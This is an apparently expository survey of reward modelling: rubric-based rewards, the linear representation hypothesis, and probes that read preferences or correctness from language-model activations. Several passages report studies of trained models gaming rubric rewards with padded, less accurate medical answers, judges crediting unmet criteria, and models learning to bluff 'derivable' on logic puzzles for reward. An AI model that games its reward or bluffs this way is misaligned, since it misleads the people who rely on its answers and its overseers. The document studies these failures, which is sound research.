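ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two answers. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model that supplied its activations scored 83.6, and a model over 40 times as large scored 89.3. ArmoRM also learned from detailed ratings instead of bare comparisons and corrected for length, so this doesn't show how much the gate contributed. (Later reward models take their parts from sparse autoencoders instead of human ratings.)

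### A new checklist for every question

Rubric-based rewards go further and give each prompt its own list of features. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model read each question along with a reference answer and write 7 to 20 criteria for a good response. During training, another language model, the judge, decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is

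r(x,y) = ( w₁c₁ + … + w_kc_k ) / ( w₁ + … + w_k ),

where cⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 otherwise. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a listed pitfall counts for 0.8.

One of their medical examples asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the safe recommendation is about 150, because correcting the problem too fast is dangerous. Under the rubric, a response that recommends 780 units can earn credit for the formula (1.0), for using the patient's data (0.7), for interpreting a test result (0.3) and for mentioning the danger of overcorrection (0.8). That is 2.8 out of 5.2, or 0.54. A brief response that recommends 150 units and explains why earns 1.0 + 0.7 + 0.8 = 2.5, or 0.48. The dangerous response gets the higher reward, even though the rubric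 lists the safe dose as essential.

Gunjal and colleagues compared the weighted sum with a single overall score from a judge given the same rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each reward and tested both models on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, which has its own criteria written by physicians.

| Reward used in training | Rubrics written by o3-mini | Rubrics written by GPT-4o |
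|---|---|---|
| Fixed weighted sum | 0.256 | 0.298 |
| Judge's overall score | 0.311 | 0.319 |

A judge with no rubric produced a model that scored 0.249, so the weighted sum of o3-mini's criteria was barely better than no criteria. An overall score can reflect interactions between the criteria or qualities that aren't on the list, and the comparison doesn't show which of these the weighted sum was missing. The fixed sum has the advantage that people can check it line by line.

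### How models exploit the criteria

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate two ways in which a rising rubric score can be misleading.

The judge may credit a response for meeting a criterion that it doesn't meet. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit and had three stronger models check the same responses against them. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of these credits that all three models rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%. In the most common type of error, a criterion required two things and the judge credited a response that did only one.

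The rubric may also leave out what matters. In medicine, even after training with the strong judge, the three reference models preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's response on 78.4% when they didn't. Training had made the responses more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that 90.2% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded a response for containing something. It is much harder to list every way an answer could mislead than to list the facts it should include.

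*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes part of the damage to adding up the criteria scores. In a weighted sum, a response can make up for missing the one decision that matters by meeting several easy criteria. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, a model trained on such a sum replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was not to bury the referral in text. The incentive was visible before training. Inserting the name of a relevant item into an answer, without any analysis, raised the reward by 7.3 points on average, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9.

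The researchers then changed how the criteria combined while keeping their wording the same. In one version, they sorted the criteria into a few groups and gave credit for a group only if every criterion in it held:

reward for a group = (total weight of the group) × q₁ × q₂ × … × q_m,

where each q is 1 if its criterion holds and 0 if it doesn't. These products are interaction features again, and they change what is worth learning. Suppose a model meets two easy criteria 90% of the time and a critical one 10% of the time, independently, and each has a weight of 1. In a plain sum, improving on any of them pays at the same rate, 1. In a group, an easy criterion pays 3 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.27 and the critical one pays 3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 2.43.

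The table shows results for a small model trained on medical questions. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria like those used in training, and appropriateness is the score on physicians' criteria not used in training.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, responses 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
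| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that the weighted sum had lost, and using an overall score recovered 10.7. Adding up separate criteria therefore explains about a third of the damage in medicine. Much of the rest probably comes from what the criteria omit, and from still adding up the groups' rewards, so that extra material still raises the reward. The last row's method, which voids a group if the response does something like delay urgent care, still produced responses three times as long as the original model's.

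Medicine was the worst case. In science, regrouping the criteria without rewriting them recovered little. In creative writing, the plain weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points, and the paper doesn't explain why. Language-model judges gave all these scores. When judges compared the medical responses without a rubric, they preferred the original model to the one trained on the weighted sum, but they disagreed about whether the method in the last row beat the original.

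Other proposals keep the sum and try to make it harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so the list the model optimises keeps changing. If the criteria have equal weights, though, a response's average reward over the random lists is the same as its reward on the full list, so meeting easy criteria can still make up for failing a critical one. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubrics before training.

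## Whether language models represent concepts as directions, 2013 to 2026

In rubric-based training, a judge reads the whole answer to decide whether it meets a criterion such as "recommends the safe dose". If a language model's activations already encode such properties, a learner could read them from the activations instead of using a judge. The linear representation hypothesis (LRH) is the claim that networks represent concepts as directions in their activation space, so that moving the activations further along a direction means more of that concept. A linear reward head also reads off a single direction, w, but this similarity alone does not show that the LRH supplies the features that linear rewards have always lacked.

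### Arithmetic with words

In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found regularities in word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a program learns for each word from the text around it. Subtracting the vector for *man* from the vector for *king* and adding the vector for *woman* gives a vector whose nearest word, apart from those three, is often *queen*. This suggests that one direction, roughly "male to female", leads both from *man* to *woman* and from *king* to *queen*.

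*Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) tested how many relations work this way, using 99,200 analogy questions that covered 40 relations. GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, scored 80.4% on an older test but only 28.5% on this one. The older test had few relations, and more than half of its questions about meaning concerned countries and their capitals. On the new test, a second kind of word vector scored 79% on capitals and 71% on regular plurals, but 0% on matching animals to their homes (fox to den). A failure could mean that the vectors don't contain the relation, or that they contain it in a form other than a constant offset.

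### Strong, weak and causal versions

Researchers at Anthropic popularised the modern form of the linear representation hypothesis (LRH) in 2022. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. It distinguishes several versions, including the strong LRH, that all the features a network uses are directions, and the weak LRH, that some are. One good counterexample would refute the strong version, but no number of them can refute the weak version, because it allows for features that aren't directions.

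In 2023, Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch proposed a causal version built on pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as *king* and *queen*. It has three parts:

- The differences between the words in each pair all lie along a shared direction (the subspace claim).
- A linear probe can measure the concept (the measurement claim).
- Adding a vector to the activations changes the concept (the intervention claim).

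The mathematics is simplest at the last layer. There, a language model gives each possible next word y a probability proportional to exp(h·u_y), where h is the vector of activations and u_y is a fixed vector for that word. The denominators cancel in a ratio of two probabilities, so

log( P(queen) / P(king) ) = h·(u_queen − u_king).

If v is the vector in brackets, h·v measures how much higher the model's logit is for *queen* than for *king*, and adding αv to the activations raises this difference by α‖v‖². Both facts follow from the architecture, just as a reward model's score is linear in its last activations because a linear head computes it. But it is an empirical finding that nearly the same v works for *woman* and *man*. Park and colleagues found such directions in Llama 2 7B for gender, plurals, English to French, and countries to capitals, but not for the relation between a part and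 its whole.

They also proved that the three claims coincide under a suitable way of measuring lengths and angles. Unrelated concepts had perpendicular directions under that measure, but Lee and colleagues point out that this is weak evidence, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular too. The proof covers only the last layer. The definition requires opposites, so it has no obvious application to a concept like the Golden Gate Bridge.

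### Black and white, mine and yours

Whether a concept appears to be represented linearly can depend on the choice of feature, and the clearest example comes from the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares and flip each other's discs. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a small language model that learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without being shown a board. Nonlinear probes could read the position of the discs from the model's activations, but linear probes did poorly, so the network seemed to represent the board nonlinearly.

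In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same network to classify each square as the current player's, the opponent's or empty, rather than as black, white or empty.

| Probe | Accuracy at the first layer read | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, black or white | 62.2% | 75.0% |
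| Nonlinear, black or white | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine or yours | 90.9% | 99.6% |

Always guessing the likeliest state of each square gives 61.8%, so the first linear probe had learned rather little.

The reason is again the exclusive-or problem. Count a disc as +1 if it is mine and −1 if it is yours, and count the turn as +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black exactly when the product of these two numbers is +1, and no weighted sum of them can match that product. The board can therefore be linear when discs are described as mine or yours but nonlinear when they are described as black or white, just as the linearity of value depended on the description in the example of virtue, happiness and desert.

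A probe can accurately read information that the network doesn't use, so Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction for one square to the activations at each layer and compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly fewer than with the earlier study's more complicated method. The network doesn't rely only on these directions, though. Late in the game, it often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board became readable.

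Nanda and colleagues knew which concept to look for, but a sparse autoencoder doesn't need labeled concepts. It rewrites each vector of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic used one on Claude 3 Sonnet and found directions for the Golden Gate Bridge, security flaws, deception and sycophancy. Turning up the bridge direction made the model write about the bridge. This is good evidence that the model uses that direction, but weaker evidence for the LRH in general, because a sparse autoencoder describes activations as sums of directions whether or not another description would fit better.

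### Circles, spirals and missing relations

Language models represent some concepts with shapes other than a single direction. Lee and colleagues' survey collects the main cases. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points on a circle, and the months as points on another. Three other models represent the numbers used in two-digit addition as points on a spiral.

A circle suits the days of the week because Sunday is next to Monday, but it limits which preferences a weighted sum can represent. Suppose the delivery robot's owner prefers weekend deliveries and is indifferent among weekdays. If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, a weighted sum of the two coordinates that treats Saturday and Sunday alike gives them 0.90 each, up to scale. Friday and Monday then get 0.22, Tuesday and Thursday −0.62, and Wednesday −1. Friday scores 1.22 more than Wednesday,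 although the owner values them equally, and Saturday scores only 0.68 more than Friday. A separate direction for *weekend* would solve the problem, if the model has one.

How strongly circular features count against the LRH depends on what "linear" means. In 2024, Anthropic's interpretability researchers argued in their online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, that whether features behave linearly in the mathematical sense matters much more than whether each takes up one dimension. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) also treats a feature that needs a plane as compatible with linearity. This seems a reasonable defence of the methods, which can look for planes as well as lines. But it gives up the idea of one number per concept, which a reward w·φ needs.

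For other features, researchers looked for a linear form and found none. In 2025, Jack Merullo and colleagues tested whether a linear map could take a model's activations for a subject to those for a related object, such as from a country to its capital. This worked for pairs that often appear together in the training text but failed for rarer ones, such as companies and their chief executives. An earlier study had found the same contrast, even though the model knew both kinds of fact well. If the pattern extends beyond relations, rare concepts are the least likely to have a usable direction, including rare dangers that are most important to capture in a reward.

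### How many features fit in one layer

A model seems to need far more concepts than it has activations in a layer. The usual explanation is superposition, in which concepts are represented by directions that overlap slightly. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) worked out how many concepts can fit this way and found that the number depends on a distinction earlier work often missed.

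Let a layer have d activations and m features, with at most k of the features present in any one text. The layer *represents* the features linearly if its activations are

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m,

where zᵢ, between −1 and 1, is the strength of feature i and aᵢ is its direction. A learner can *read* the features linearly if each has a probe vector bᵢ for which bᵢ·h is within ε of zᵢ. Substituting the first formula into the second gives

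bᵢ·h = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + Σ zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ), summed over every other feature j.

The last sum is interference, the amount by which other features disturb the reading.

If the reader may use any method, classical results on compressed sensing show that d on the order of k·log(m/k) is enough. Garg and colleagues prove that linear probes need at least about (k²/log k)·log(m/k), and that k²·log m is enough when ε is fixed. With linear probes, the required d therefore grows almost in proportion to k², rather than roughly in proportion to k. Adding a constant and an activation function to each probe doesn't change these bounds much.

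The proof that k²·log m activations are enough uses random directions. If every pair of directions overlaps by less than ε/k, then k features together disturb a reading by less than ε. Random directions of length 1 overlap this little once d exceeds about 4k²·ln(m)/ε². For a million features, ten of them present at once, and readings accurate to within 0.5, that is about 22,000 activations. The requirement depends much more on how many concepts a text involves at once than on how many the model can represent. Raising the total to a billion features increases it to about 33,000, while keeping the total at a million but having twenty present at once increases it to about 88,000.

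Linear probes may therefore be unable to read everything people care about accurately from a frozen model, even if the model represents all of it linearly. This limit may not apply to a head that reads one particular reward, since only that reading has to be accurate. But building arbitrary rewards from a list of features requires accurate readings of all the features, and the errors add up. If each reading is off by up to ε, the weighted sum can be off by as much as ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values.

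The direction that represents a feature can also differ from the direction used to read it. Suppose *detailed* has the direction (1, 0) and *dangerous* has (1, 1). Each probe must measure its own feature and ignore the other, so the probe for *detailed* is (1, −1) and the probe for *dangerous* is (0, 1). Adding (1, 0) to the activations raises detail by 1 and leaves danger unchanged, whereas adding the probe (1, −1) raises detail by 2 and lowers danger by 1. Yao and colleagues argue that probes and steering vectors are different mathematical objects, even though both are lists of numbers of the same length. A reward head is a probe, so its weights can be used to score an answer, but not necessarily to work out how to change the activations to get a better one.

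### One model, one layer, one feature, one dataset

Lee and colleagues conclude that "Is the linear representation hypothesis true?" has no answer as it stands. They propose replacing it with a claim about a particular model, layer, feature and dataset, namely that some linear function of the layer's activations predicts the feature with an average error on the dataset of at most a stated tolerance. Whether the model uses that representation is a separate question, which researchers can test by changing the activations and seeing whether the output changes to match.

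The evidence supports each item on this list. The Othello results show that the choice of feature matters, and the analogy tests show that the choice of dataset matters. Two studies can also use the same name for different features. One study of "gender" turned *king* into *queen*, while another examined gender bias in sentences about a nurse. The theory mostly concerns the last layer, but probes and interventions usually work best in the middle layers. In a study of concepts including truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy, the best layer was the 15th of 28. Nobody has fully explained this pattern. It is awkward for frozen reward models because their linear heads normally read the last layer.

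As with any linear head, a fair test of the probe needs examples outside its training data. Even then, the result holds only for D, and training a policy on the probe's outputs is likely to produce answers unlike those in D.

Taken strictly, though, the proposal leaves researchers with an endless list of small results that may not apply to the next model. They would like a rule that predicts which features will be linear, which Lee and colleagues list as an open problem. Merullo and colleagues' finding about frequency is a start, and no single test of one model, layer, feature and dataset could have produced it.

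### Single neurons as units of meaning

Most work on directions assumes that a network's individual neurons are hard to interpret. A neuron here computes one number from the activations, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result back to the activations, so each neuron already has its own direction. Early studies found neurons that responded to unrelated things, most famously one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition explained why this happened, and sparse autoencoders were supposed to separate the things each neuron responded to.

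In 2026 several groups argued that this step may be unnecessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computations about as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. They also found that about a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model made verbs agree with their subjects.

The boldest version came in October from Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate cases, and estimates that about 90% of the cases in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. In Cammarata's account,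 many odd combinations arise because a neuron starts by detecting one thing and then comes to detect related things. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how strong an activation must be to count and on what counts as one thing.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studied a larger Qwen model that sends each piece of text to a few of its many "expert" sub-networks. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Given short written descriptions of the neurons, another model could distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The paper also reports that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

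A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needs for each token (a word or piece of a word) fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, which leaves many more to interpret. The reply doesn't test the 90% figure.

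*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellows programme, examined what neurons contribute as well as what activates them. It found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper. Knowing this makes the neuron easier to understand but no better as a feature for a reward, because any weight on it would affect the reward for questions about cracking passwords and questions about the Gospels in the same way.

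*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) suggests that neurons are better for control than for measurement. It reports that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

If most neurons have a meaning that a person can read, a model comes with a list of features that are at least partly known, but the list is so long that it causes a problem. The figures for the largest Gemma 3 model imply about 1.3 million neurons. With a weight for each, the square root in Zhu and colleagues' bound would rise from the earlier 0.20 to about 3.6. A learner would have to assume that nearly all the weights are zero, or choose a short list and risk leaving out a feature that matters.

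### What a direction for each concept leaves open

Even the strong LRH is only a claim about how a network stores concepts, and it doesn't imply anything about how their values combine. If the delivery robot had perfect directions for *fast* and *fragile*, it would still need a third direction for their product.

Even a single concept may need an extra direction. Suppose a model has a direction that perfectly represents the size of a dose, and a patient needs about 150 units and would be harmed by either 20 or 780. With only this direction for the dose, any weighted sum makes a larger dose always better or always worse. The reward head also needs a direction for something like "close to the right dose", which depends on the patient as well as the number.

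A large model may well have directions for some combinations, such as "careless with something breakable". But the Othello network shows that a model can represent the parts of a combination without having a direction for the combination itself. A linear probe on its activations could tell almost perfectly whether a piece was "mine or yours", and whose turn it is depends only on whether the move number is odd or even. Together these determine whether the piece is black or white, yet the best linear probe for black or white was wrong a quarter of the time.

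Training didn't require that network to make colour easy to read, because it could predict legal moves without using colour. Training a language model only to predict text likewise doesn't require it to make what people value easy to read, so the frozen model may lack some directions that a linear head needs. The model might still have a single direction for how good an outcome is overall. Researchers have looked for one with probes for preference and utility, but the LRH doesn't imply that it exists.

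## Tests of reading rewards from language models, 2025 and 2026

If a language model had directions for everything people care about, or a single direction for how good an outcome is, a linear head could read a reward from the frozen model. The guarantees for linear rewards in known features would then apply again. In 2025 and 2026, researchers trained probes to predict models' choices, the correctness of their answers, and people's preferences. Few of these experiments aimed to rescue the old methods, but together they test what a rescue would need:

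1. The features stay fixed while the learner fits the weights.
2. They include nearly everything that matters.
3. A weighted sum of them gives the right reward, so any interaction that matters already has its own direction.
4. They keep their meaning in new contexts and after further training.
5. The learned weights reward what people value, rather than something that merely accompanied it in the data.

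How well a probe works as a reward also depends on what it predicts. A probe could predict very accurately which answer the model would choose and still be a bad reward, if the model would choose badly. A probe for whether an answer is correct is more useful, but it could still reward dangerous answers, such as correct instructions for making a poison.

### A model's own preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot. They gave each outcome x a utility with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), chosen to fit

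P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is Thurstone's model, a close relative of Bradley–Terry. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are ½, the model chooses x 84% of the time. Such utilities fitted larger models better, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle.

Mazeika and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict the utilities from a model's activations for each description. As models grew, the best probe came to predict choices nearly as well as utilities fitted to each outcome separately. So a large model's activations seem to contain something close to a single number for how much the model favours an outcome.

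But that number describes the model's choices, which may be very different from what people want. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and a perfect probe for its utilities would reproduce that preference. Mazeika and colleagues warn against confusing reward models with a language model's own values. They suggest retraining models' utilities to match those of a citizens' assembly, which requires learning those values from people.

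In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two models choose between tasks to carry out, instead of between outcomes. They fitted utilities to each model's choices and trained a linear probe to predict those utilities from the model's activations, using 4,000 tasks. On 1,000 unseen tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.867 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.943 for Qwen-3.5-122B. When the test tasks came from a topic left out of training, the correlations were still 0.834 and 0.872. A linear probe did worse when it used a separate text encoder's representation of the task's content instead of the model's activations.

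The direction also affects choices. When the researchers added it to Gemma's activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other, the model chose the first task about 1% or 99% of the time, depending on the sign. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

It is less clear that these utilities are goals. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models, and these predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a specific outcome if the work won a competition. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking. Judges who couldn't see the offer compared the results.

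| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-utility outcome against low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Urged to do well against not urged | 76.8% |
| Called "world-class" against called "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure has a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%, so the models' preferences made no detectable difference. The models could evidently do better work when urged to, and the last row suggests that they didn't ignore the offers. The lack of a difference is consistent with the steering result, since a direction could control which task a model picks without affecting how well it does the task. But it means a probe for choices may not reveal what a model will work towards.

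### Whether an answer is correct

Probes for correctness have the best practical results. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a small reward model called SWIFT. Best-of-N sampling means generating N answers and returning the one with the highest reward. Normally a second large model computes the reward from each answer's text. SWIFT instead computes it from the activations that the generating model produced while writing the answer.

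Let h_t be the activations from all layers at token t. SWIFT computes

r_t = w·h_t + b, g_t = σ(u·h_t + c), R = Σ g_t r_t / Σ g_t,

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The token's reward is r_t, and g_t sets how much that token counts. Guo and colleagues fitted the weights on 6,000 questions per dataset, with eight answers to each, labelled only as correct or incorrect.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, SWIFT's choices were correct 57.5% of the time on average, across three models and three values of N. The best conventional reward model averaged 52.9%, although it had 7.5 billion parameters and SWIFT had at most 300,000. SWIFT had some advantage because it trained on answers from the model it was judging, but a conventional reward model that Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on the same answers reached only 51.1%. On GSM8K, which has easier problems, SWIFT scored 89.0%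 and the fine-tuned model 88.4%, and the fine-tuned model scored higher in some settings.

In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) introduced POISE, a reinforcement learning method that uses a linear probe to predict how often the model being trained will answer a given prompt correctly. Training subtracts this prediction from the actual reward, so an answer counts as good only if it beats the model's usual performance on that prompt. To avoid biasing the update, POISE has the model write two answers to each prompt and makes the prediction for each from the model's activations on the other. Across 17 benchmarks, Qwen3-4B averaged 58.1 after training with POISE and 56.8 with DAPO, a leading method that needs more answers per prompt.

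Part of the probe's signal is probably just the model's uncertainty. The model's average uncertainty about the next token, used without any activations, had a correlation of 0.780 with its success rate, compared with 0.834 for the full probe.

Predicting correctness may also require only a small part of the activations. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, found that a probe could drop over 99% of a layer's activations and predict correctness about as well as before. If that held for rewards in general, a learner would need far fewer weights and therefore far fewer comparisons. But this probe was a two-layer nonlinear network. Xu and colleagues also set the most important 1% of activations to zero, one layer at a time, which cut a model's accuracy on MATH problems from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. They call this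 evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen activations may just be unusually large.

Correctness is a convenient target for two reasons that don't apply to most things people value. A program can label as many answers as the learner needs, and a model trained to solve problems can use an estimate of whether it is succeeding.

### Which answer people prefer

The results for human preferences are much weaker, and one of the most striking turned out to be wrong. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) tested whether a person's preference between two replies can be read from a frozen model's activations. It used Ouro-2.6B-Thinking and replies from Anthropic's public data on helpfulness and harmlessness. The first version reported 84.5% accuracy for a linear probe and 95.2% for a nonlinear evaluator. The third version, from November 2026, reports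 61.5% and 64.7%.

Kirin traces the errors to missing controls. The evaluator's test always showed the preferred reply first, and the evaluator had learned to favour whichever reply came first. It scored 94.9% on a rerun of that test, but 19.2% when the replies were swapped. The linear probe's test included examples made from the same pairs as its training data. The second version corrected both problems but began cutting off the ends of long conversations, where the two replies differ. That made the probe look four to five points worse than it was.

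The corrected 61.5% is still better than the 51.8% from picking the longer reply, and it is close to the 59–60% that Cho and Sun got from a linear head on a different frozen model. As with their result, we can't tell from the accuracy alone whether the shortfall comes from missing features or from disagreement between people.

Training the same model with and without frozen features separates the two causes better. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, did this for models that judge answers about images. With the same 15,000 curated preference pairs, training the whole network instead of only a linear head raised accuracy on a benchmark by 11 points, to 61.3%. Label noise was the same in both cases, so the frozen activations at that layer must have lacked relevant information, or at least not had it in a form that a linear head could learn from those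 pairs.

Activations from other layers may contain more information than those from the last layer. In one of the four sizes of Qwen3-VL tested, reading a middle layer instead of the last one improved accuracy by 5.8 points, and the last layer was never the best.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, came closer to building a strong reward model that is linear in named features. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle of a Llama 3 model, discarded the later layers, and added a linear head that computes the reward from the autoencoder's features. The largest version of this model, SARM, has 65,536 features, with at most 192 active for any answer. It scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a strong conventional model of similar origin and 72.3 for GPT-4.1.

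The features weren't fixed, though, because Zhang and colleagues froze the autoencoder but trained all the layers beneath it on the preference data. What activated a given feature could therefore change while the head's weights were being fitted. When the researchers replaced the autoencoder with a random layer of the same size, the score fell only to 68.4, which suggests that the lower layers can adapt to almost any set of features. GPT-4o described the features after training, so its descriptions describe the finished model. A person can use them to inspect SARM's reward, but theorems that assume φ was chosen in advance don't apply to it.

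Inspecting the features and their weights still has some use. Increasing the weight on one safety feature raised the scores of good answers to safety questions and barely changed other scores. Readers can also find weights to question. For example, SARM gives a slightly larger positive weight to a feature for calculations and programming than to one for ethical considerations.

### Whether a weighted sum is enough

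Choi and colleagues compared linear regression with seven multilayer networks on the same inputs. The table shows the linear probe and the best multilayer network by each measure.

| Probe | Correlation with success rate | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.834 | 0.124 |
| Nine layers, 512 units each | 0.814 | 0.133 |
| Three layers, 1,024 units each | 0.801 | 0.117 |

None of the networks beat the linear probe on correlation, though two had a lower average error. This is a good practical reason to use a linear probe, but only weak evidence that the success rate is linear in the activations. The networks can also represent any linear function, so if they do worse on new prompts, the cause is the training method or a lack of data.

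A small nonlinear network did predict human preferences better than a linear probe. Kirin gave both the same 512 numbers computed from each reply's activations, and the network picked the preferred reply 2.3 percentage points more often (95% interval 1.5 to 3.1). The gain is small, but human preferences are the target that matters most for rewards. SWIFT isn't strictly linear either, because the weight g_t on each token depends on the activations.

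A linear probe can still capture an interaction that the network has already computed. Gilg and colleagues compared the probe's scores for harmful tasks and harmless versions of the same tasks. When Gemma acted as its usual assistant, the harmful tasks scored 4.52 lower than the harmless ones. When it was prompted to play an evil character, they scored 1.15 higher. No weighted sum of *harmful* and *evil character* can produce this reversal, just as no weighted sum of *fast* and *fragile* can represent the delivery robot's reward. The network must have combined the task with the character before the layer that the probe reads.

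### New characters and further training

That reversal is useful for predicting what a character will choose, but it would be dangerous in a reward. A reward head trained on the assistant's activations would start to reward harm when a user persuaded the model to play a villain.

The probe's readings depend on context, not only on the assistant's preferences. The evil character's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the assistant's, but the probe trained on the assistant predicted them with a correlation of +0.243. This prediction is weak, so the two characters share only part of whatever the probe measures. Much smaller changes of context, such as the prompt "you adore cheese", also shifted the probe's readings for tasks about cheese in line with the model's choices.

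Further training can also change the readings. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained small models on logic puzzles that ask whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. They rewarded the answer "derivable" even without a proof, but rewarded "underivable" only with a certificate that a program accepted. Under some reward values, the models learned to bluff, answering "derivable" almost every time.

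Before this training, Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a linear probe for whether a puzzle's conclusion is derivable. They then applied it unchanged to ten models that had learned to bluff. Given one derivable and one underivable puzzle, the probe still ranked them correctly 92–99% of the time. With its original cutoff, however, it classified 55–98% of the underivable puzzles as derivable. In the models that ended up honest, the same cutoff was 91–99.6% accurate.

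So the direction remained, but the scores of underivable puzzles had shifted along it. A shift that affects false claims more than true ones changes how much truth counts relative to the other terms in the reward, though a uniform shift would be harmless.

The probe's score wasn't part of these models' reward, so training didn't reward them for fooling it. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a test by Thomas Fel and colleagues, also from November 2026, of the harder case where the score is used in training. A probe fitted before training stayed largely reliable as long as no gradient passed through it. (With a gradient, training can adjust the activations directly to raise the score.) They also cite a finding by Nabi that reinforcement learning can rotate a probe's direction while a newly fitted probe remains just as accurate. So even if a model still represents something, a probe fitted earlier may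 no longer read it accurately.

POISE avoids the problem by refitting its probe at every step, which kept the probe's accuracy stable throughout training. This works because a program supplies new correctness labels at each step. Refitting a probe for human values would require new human judgments each time, and a rescue was supposed to reduce the need for those.

### Two rewards with the same score

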